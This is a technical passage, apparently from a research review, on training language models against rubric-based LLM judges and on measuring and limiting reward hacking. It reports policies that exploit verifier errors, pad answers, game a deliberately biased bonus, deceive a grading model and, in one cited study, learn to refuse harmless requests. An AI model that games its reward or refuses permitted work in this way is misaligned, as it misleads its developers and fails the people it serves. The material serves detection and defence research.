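Splitting the judgement into separate criteria reduces noise much as voting does. If a verifier gets each of ten equally weighted criteria wrong 10% of the time, independently, the random error in the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.3 for a single yes-or-no verdict. But consistent mistakes in the policy's favour don't average out. A verifier that counts any mention of bleeding as a description of the warning signs will raise the short answer's reward to 1.00 every time.

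### One call or many

A verifier can check the whole rubric in one call or make a separate call for each criterion. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same models, with and without a written rationale before each verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on satisfied criteria and the accuracy on unsatisfied criteria. Guessing scores 50%.

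| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, no rationale | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole rubric, with rationale | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Separate calls, no rationale | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Separate calls, with rationale | 77.4% | 82.2% |

These models have fixed weights, so the gains come from extra compute and the way the task is divided. The test probably exaggerates the benefit of separate calls, because Pan and colleagues built it from criteria on which four judges had disagreed when checking the whole rubric at once, which are the cases where that method does worst. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical responses one criterion at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

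*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, for three language models, grading with separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, published their training experiment in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. Everything else stayed the same.

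A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but never supplied a reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both domains. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave undeserved credit, which a policy can exploit.

To separate exploitation from real improvement, the researchers looked only at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. They evaluated it on 300 test prompts every 25 steps. At checkpoint $t$, let $N_k=1$ if the verifier credits criterion $k$ but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_k=1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

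$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

summed over all criteria for all test prompts. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 16, the rate is 40%. This is a cautious measure, because a credit doesn't count as wrong if even one panel member accepts it.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
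| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The first figures for GPT-4o-mini were already high, probably because new credits include many ordinary mistakes, such as a verdict that changes when the policy rewords its answer. The later rise is better evidence of learned exploitation than the high starting figures. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

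The policies improved overall despite frequent exploitation. The panel's average reward for the medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then fell to 0.35. The policies kept most of their real gains, even though most of the new credits they received late in training were undeserved.

The remaining 15–28% for gpt-oss-120b is harder to interpret. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, it scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science on a combined measure of precision and recall, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The panel may therefore be wrong when the two disagree, though three models rejecting the same credit is stronger evidence than one model granting it.

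These results favour stronger verification, but they don't isolate the effect of compute because the two verifiers are different models and only gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model. Both checked the whole rubric in one call and wrote an explanation for each criterion, so the experiment did not vary the number of calls or votes.

Other experiments that changed the verifier had mixed results. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with three judges of different strengths on the same rubrics produced policies of similar quality. In *EvoLM* (2026), policies trained with a panel of five small judges scored 66.2% to 67.7%, while the policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3%. However, the evaluator was a judge also used in training, which could favour the single-judge policy.

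### What the verifiers got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted a response that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point.

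*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a related failure, in which a generic statement earns the same credit as the specific information or action the criterion requires. If this happens repeatedly, GRPO reinforces generic statements, which are usually easier to write.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly identical. The researchers conclude that these mistakes reflect general limits of rubric checking rather than weaknesses of one model. The method may have made the proportions look more alike than they were, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the subject matter when describing each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into a few broad categories.

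The similar mix also doesn't show that the exploits transfer to other judges. An undeserved credit is counted only if all three panel members reject it, so the count omits any exploit that fools even one of them. If a stronger verifier left mainly the exploits that fool every judge, the measured exploitation rate would fall even though those exploits remained.

### Quality on HealthBench

HealthBench is a public collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade both medical policies on 1,000 of its prompts, as a check with different rubrics and a different grader.

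| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Trained against gpt-oss-120b | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

The policy trained against the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, which is overoptimisation. The policy trained against the strong verifier kept improving until step 350 and then stayed near its best. It showed little sign of overoptimisation, although a run of 450 steps would have missed the late changes that Liu and colleagues saw.

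*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer policies, again with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. On a harder part of HealthBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

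One remedy was to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no trick earned credit every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined after their peaks, but by less.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse response a higher score, because the rubric may omit something important. In the warfarin example, suppose the long answer also states that aspirin is a safe substitute. This advice is dangerous because aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding. No criterion mentions aspirin, so the long answer still earns 1.00 and the short, safe one earns 0.75.

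More compute can't correct a rubric's omissions. The response affects the reward only through the answers $g_1,\dots,g_K$ to the rubric's questions, so two responses for which the correct answers are the same must earn the same reward, whatever else they contain. Reasoning for a thousand tokens about each criterion, or taking sixteen votes on it, can make those answers more reliable but can't add a missing question, such as one about aspirin.

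*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example from medical coding in which a response lists an external cause, such as a fall, as the patient's principal diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the response meets all four criteria because the rubric requires only that the code appear. Generated rubrics can also reward false certainty. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a response that stated an unsupported probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest answer.

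To see whether this happened in training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. The panel also rated the trained policy and the original on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
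|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' contents may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to criteria that reward being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

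Part of the preference for the original model may come from the instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. On HealthBench, where criteria of the second kind have more than twice the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Without the rubrics, the panel still preferred the original model there, but on just 57% of the prompts with a clear majority winner.

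The stronger verifier reduced the decline in overall quality. When GPT-5.4 judged quality without the rubrics, the decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. A detailed rubric is not enough for a weaker judge, as Liu and colleagues found with their answer-only judge.

### How the program adds up the criteria

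*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly disputes the explanation that the rubrics were incomplete. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics. The policy's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria for the main decision in each case fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

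The researchers blame the weighted sum used to combine the rubric's criteria. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to write, so a policy can make up for missing the decision with enough easy advice. To test this explanation, they kept the wording of the training criteria and changed only how the criteria counted toward the score.

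| How the criteria count | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while limiting the length recovered almost none. But no version came close to the original model on the physicians' criteria, so the sum can't fully explain the loss. Asking for one overall score also lets the judge consider things that no criterion mentions, so its success may partly reflect an incomplete rubric.

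The damage also varied by subject. After training on the weighted sum, a similar measure of quality fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, it was uncertain whether training helped or hurt, because the two gold judges disagreed. When they compared responses without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%.

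### The self-internalization gap

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every test response, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a warning signal based on the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable each response is under the same policy, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is the average over all these responses of

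$$\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}.$$

If the average log-probability per token is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely with the rubric. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If training starts to teach the policy something else, the gap stops closing or widens again.

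The signal works only if the policy can already write good answers when it has the rubric. The untrained model could do this with the medical rubrics. The panel scored its answers 0.75, about twice the best score it reached without the rubrics after training against GPT-4o-mini.

In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, both peaked at step 250. The verifier's own reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

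However, the gap can't show whether a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how close the policy has come to its own rubric-guided answers. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the panel that judged without rubrics preferred the original model to the final policy.

### Verifiers with a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a verifier's mistakes a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by adding a known mistake on purpose. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second checked for a particular irrelevant feature. The reward was

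$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The bonus is a systematic error by design. The score without it shows whether the policy is still improving, although it comes from a language model that may have other biases.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for one of four features: certain words, a blessing phrase, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each bonus on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

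| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how often the feature appeared in successful responses compared with unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association. Within each set of prompts, features with a lower ratio took longer to spread. The researchers suggest that ordinary training reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good answers, which makes the bonus easier to find. Six runs are too few to establish this. A feature's initial frequency may also matter, as Lyu and colleagues found with exposure.

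How fast exploitation spread after it began depended more on how hard the feature was to produce. When told directly to include each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, the blessing and the self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly.

The harm from exploitation also depended on the feature. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. A bonus for certain words limited the rise to 44.4, and a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. The self-praise bonus also lowered the score on an instruction-following test, from the original model's 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with that bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

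## Detecting exploitation and updating the judge during training

A judge learns from responses collected before a training run starts, while the policy's responses change with every update. The judge can therefore become less accurate during the run even though its weights stay the same. This can happen because the policy is exploiting the judge, or because the policy has improved and now writes responses unlike those in the judge's training data.

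### How judges cope with newer responses

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose when the responses come from better models. They had nine models answer competition maths problems 20 times each. The four weaker models, most of them older, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five stronger ones were right 42% to 50% of the time. Each test item paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

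The researchers trained old judges on the weaker models' answers and new judges on the stronger models' answers. They used three base models and three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on judgements by GPT-4o, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of right and wrong judgements, and both together. The figures are in percentage points.

| Judge and training method | Old judge's change from weaker to stronger models' answers | New judge's lead on stronger models' answers | New judge's lead on weaker models' answers |
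|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion, DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion, both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral, 8 billion, SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral, 8 billion, DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, 8 billion, both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral, 24 billion, SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral, 24 billion, DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
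| Mistral, 24 billion, both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

Every old judge did worse on the stronger models' answers. Part of this drop may be due to harder questions, since a strong model gives both right and wrong answers mainly to questions that are hard for it. The new judges' lead on those answers is better evidence that the old judges had become outdated, because it compares old and new judges on the same pairs of answers.

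Updating an old judge also works. When Singh and colleagues trained the old DPO judges further on the stronger models' answers, their accuracy on those answers rose by about four points. This closed about half of the gap with the new judge for Llama and most or all of it for the other two.

The judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10 points. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions, even with new answers, will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on new questions.

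A verifier can fail much more severely on a new type of answer. Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of general-verifier in their runs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) used the same verifier to train a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar expressions. The model's average benchmark score fell from 13.3 to 9.5, whereas training with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier raised it to 31.8. On competition problems with mostly numerical answers, the two verifiers gave similar results, 29.9 and 30.5.

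None of the nine models in the ageing study had trained against the judges, so exploitation did not contribute to the decline it measured.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade its own answers to school maths problems without reference answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote and graded four answers to each of 128 problems, and Zhou then used DPO to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%.

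On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy then rose by three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

How large this gap can get depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers accepted and $m$ the share of correct answers rejected, the gap is

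$$(1-a)f-am\le 1-a.$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap was 9 points.

The wrong solutions the judge accepted looked like ordinary solutions with arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than the wrong solutions it accepted before training, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them.

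Self-judging can also help. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using its original version as the judge, and the trained model's average accuracy on five maths competitions rose from 35.2% to 38.8%. The judge reasoned before scoring and the policy could show its working, and either might explain the better result.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. It still accepted 72% of them when told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

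A stricter version hides the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it independently reaches the same wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When Zhou used this method as the reward in three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

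Extra compute may account for part of the benefit of solving the problem first. In a replication with a Gemma policy, the judge that did so could write up to 2,048 tokens, while judges that scored a visible answer could write up to 256. The added compute can still be modest, because a judge that writes its solution without seeing any response can reuse it to score every response to the same prompt.

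The method fails when the judge can't solve the problem. In one experiment, a judge picked the best of 16 programs, and Zhou compared the share of chosen programs the judge accepted with the share that passed their tests. Answering first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 percentage points to 23, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it can't be used to judge stories.

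Zhou used only the hidden-answer version as a training reward. If the judge can see the response while writing its own answer, a policy might learn to influence that answer too. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer to fit requirements that a policy had invented.

### Retraining the judge on the policy's outputs

Retraining can correct a judge's mistakes on the responses a policy currently writes, including exploits that someone has found and labelled. Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the source of the judge's training responses matters. They trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on answers from different models, then used each version to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the policy's accuracy on five maths competitions, with and without HMMT 2024.

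| Judge's training data | Five competitions | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| Answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.4% | 44.6% |
| Answers from the policy | 43.4% | 45.9% |

The judge trained on the policy's own answers gave the best result. Training on other models' answers was no better than leaving the judge untrained, although all three trained judges had improved on tests using the kind of answers they trained on. The evidence is thin, because nearly all of the best judge's lead over the untrained one comes from a single competition, and there was only one policy per judge. The researchers also sampled the policy's answers only once, before its training began, so they didn't test repeated updates during a run.

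Updating a judge mainly requires labels and hardware. Training this one took 18,774 answers labelled by gpt-oss-120b and 128 graphics processors. Updating it several times during a run would multiply the labelling and computation, and the policy could still find new exploits between updates.

Retraining can also make the judge worse. If the labelling model accepts an exploit, the judge learns to accept it more consistently. A weak judge may not improve. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own answers, its accuracy hardly changed, and the resulting policy scored 37.8% instead of 38.8%.

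### Checking the judge's critiques

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek system that writes mathematical proofs, retrains its verifier, and uses a second verifier to check the first. Proofs have no final number for a program to check, so the first verifier lists the problems in each proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. During training, this verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to an expert's.

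That reward has a loophole, because the verifier can give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of critiques. It checks whether the stated problems exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

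Here $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required format and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier.

As the proof writer improved, a single check could miss its subtler errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and used several meta-verifications to confirm or reject each objection. If enough of the critiques that gave a proof its lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no objection survived, it received full marks. In all other cases, the researchers discarded the proof or sent it to experts. They then trained the verifier on the labelled proofs. In the last two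 rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

Instead of taking a majority vote, a verifier can check a proof many times and reject it if any check finds a valid objection. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of finding a real flaw. A majority vote of 64 checks would almost certainly pass the proof, but the chance that at least one check finds the flaw is $1-0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%. More checks do not help if the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all. If each check also has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw in a sound proof, 96% of sound proofs will draw at least one false objection, so the rule depends on the meta-verifier to reject them.

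The proof writer also had to assess its own proofs, and this assessment had a 24% weight in its reward. Shao and colleagues say this makes the model explicitly aware of its reward function. This awareness should help if the verifier is right, but it could encourage the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues studied if the verifier is wrong.

For the hardest problems, the finished system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that the proofs were good, but Shao and colleagues don't measure exploitation or compare the system with one trained without the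 meta-verifier, so the contribution of the extra checking is unknown.

### Holding back judges from other model families

A held-back judge scores samples of the policy's work but never supplies the reward. It can reveal exploits that depend on flaws specific to the training judge, because the two judges' scores then diverge. This monitoring takes little compute. Mahmoud and colleagues graded an average of 12 test responses per training step, about 1% of the number that Liu and colleagues' training judge had to score. A developer can therefore use a much larger held-back judge, or collect many votes from it.

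Checking with a second judge fails when the exploit works on both judges. Zhou had other models re-score the answers from the 4-billion-parameter policy. Over training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Anyone who saw only these rising acceptance rates might have concluded that the policy was getting better at maths.

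Reliable references can expose some of these shared errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested three-judge panels on false claims. All three judges accepted 10 of 190 claims when they had no references, and none when they had trusted ones. Their errors were still correlated when they had references, though less strongly.

### Stopping early

Stopping a run at its best point avoids the damage that comes later. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, the gold judge's ratings imply that a story from the policy's peak would beat one from the end of the run 85% of the time. Stopping at the peak requires testing the policy and saving its weights regularly. The team tested their policies every ten steps, but their training script saved the weights only every 50, so they could lose the best version of a policy.

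Early stopping also needs a measure that falls when quality does. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak verifier, the self-internalization gap was a suitable warning sign. But in Liu and colleagues' runs against distilled reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising while the policy learned to refuse harmless requests, so a rule based on that score would never have stopped those runs.

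Stopping at the peak doesn't remove exploits either, because the saved version includes whatever the policy has learned by then.

### Hedging in best-of-n selection

For best-of-n, the equivalent of stopping early is to choose among fewer responses. Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best number. As in the analysis by Gui and colleagues, the average quality $V(n)$ of the winner among $n$ responses depends on $r(u)$, the average true quality at each quantile $u$ of the judge's scores. Setting the derivative of $V(n)$ to zero gives the condition for the best $n$:

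$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

They prove that $V(n)$ has at most one turning point, which makes the solution easy to find numerically.

As an invented example, let $r(u)=u-u^{100}$. Quality then rises with the judge's score until about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The winner's average quality is then

$$V(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+100},$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.82 at $n=10$. With 100 responses, the expected quality is 0.49, the same as for a single random response.

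Another way to hedge is to keep $n$ fixed but not always choose the top response. Soft best-of-$n$ picks each response with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. A $\lambda$ of zero gives a random choice, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-$n$. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using scores that matched the true reward except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more responses, the best $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the top score.

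Both methods need some true quality scores to set $n$ or $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could supply them, but if that judge makes the same mistakes on the highest-scoring responses, the calibration will lead to too much selection. The calibration also applies only to the policy that produced the responses, so it would have to be repeated as the policy changes during training.

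### Varying the judge's compute while a policy trains

Aggarwal and colleagues also varied how many judgements went into each reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on ordinary chat requests, with eight responses per prompt. The judge was an untrained model of the same size, and its weights were the same in every run. The scores are win rates, in percent.

| What the judge reads at one time | Sets per prompt | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
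|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One response | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each response with one chosen at random | 7 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 28 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every group of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

More judging helped steadily on hard prompts, but on other prompts the benefit peaked when responses were judged in pairs. Judging several responses together also changes the task, so the rows differ in more than compute. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did the final scoring, and Liu and colleagues found that a trained policy can deceive GPT-4.1.

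The maths runs avoid that problem because their final tests had known answers. The policy trained against the small reasoning judge scored 38.8%, while the one trained against the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 36.0%, even though Skywork-Reward-V2 has excellent static accuracy. The policy trained against the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had no special training, scored 41.9%. The judges are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but here the reasoning judges produced more accurate policies.

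*JURY-RL* (2026) describes training runs in which a proof-based verifier checked the policy's one, two or three most frequent answers. Checking more than one mainly added computation, with little benefit. In visual generation, *RewardDance* (2025) reports less exploitation as reward models grew from 1 to 26 billion parameters, although using a larger model changes the judge's weights as well as its compute.

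### When a held-back judge guides decisions

Developers often use a held-back judge to decide when to stop training, which run to keep or which training judge to replace. Each decision favours policies that the held-back judge rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole policies, and it is subject to the winner's curse that Khalaf and colleagues describe for single responses.

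Suppose 20 runs produce equally good policies, and the held-back judge's average score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest-scoring run will appear about 3.7 points better than it is. More votes from the same judge won't reduce this bias if the errors come from how it scores each policy's style. Rescoring the chosen run with a fresh judge whose errors are independent would remove the bias.

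The loss is greater when the held-back judges become part of the reward. When Zhou used three judges from different families only to re-score answers, all three accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average after training. When a policy was trained to win their unanimous approval, all three accepted 73% of its wrong answers, on a smaller sample. A larger Qwen judge that never supplied a reward went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%, so training against the panel also made wrong answers more likely to pass a judge outside it.

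A developer can limit the damage by checking the policy with one held-out judge during the run and saving a different evaluation for the end. In maths, that final evaluation can check answers against a hidden key, as Zhou's did. Open-ended tasks need human raters, whose ratings will also become biased if developers keep using them to choose between policies.
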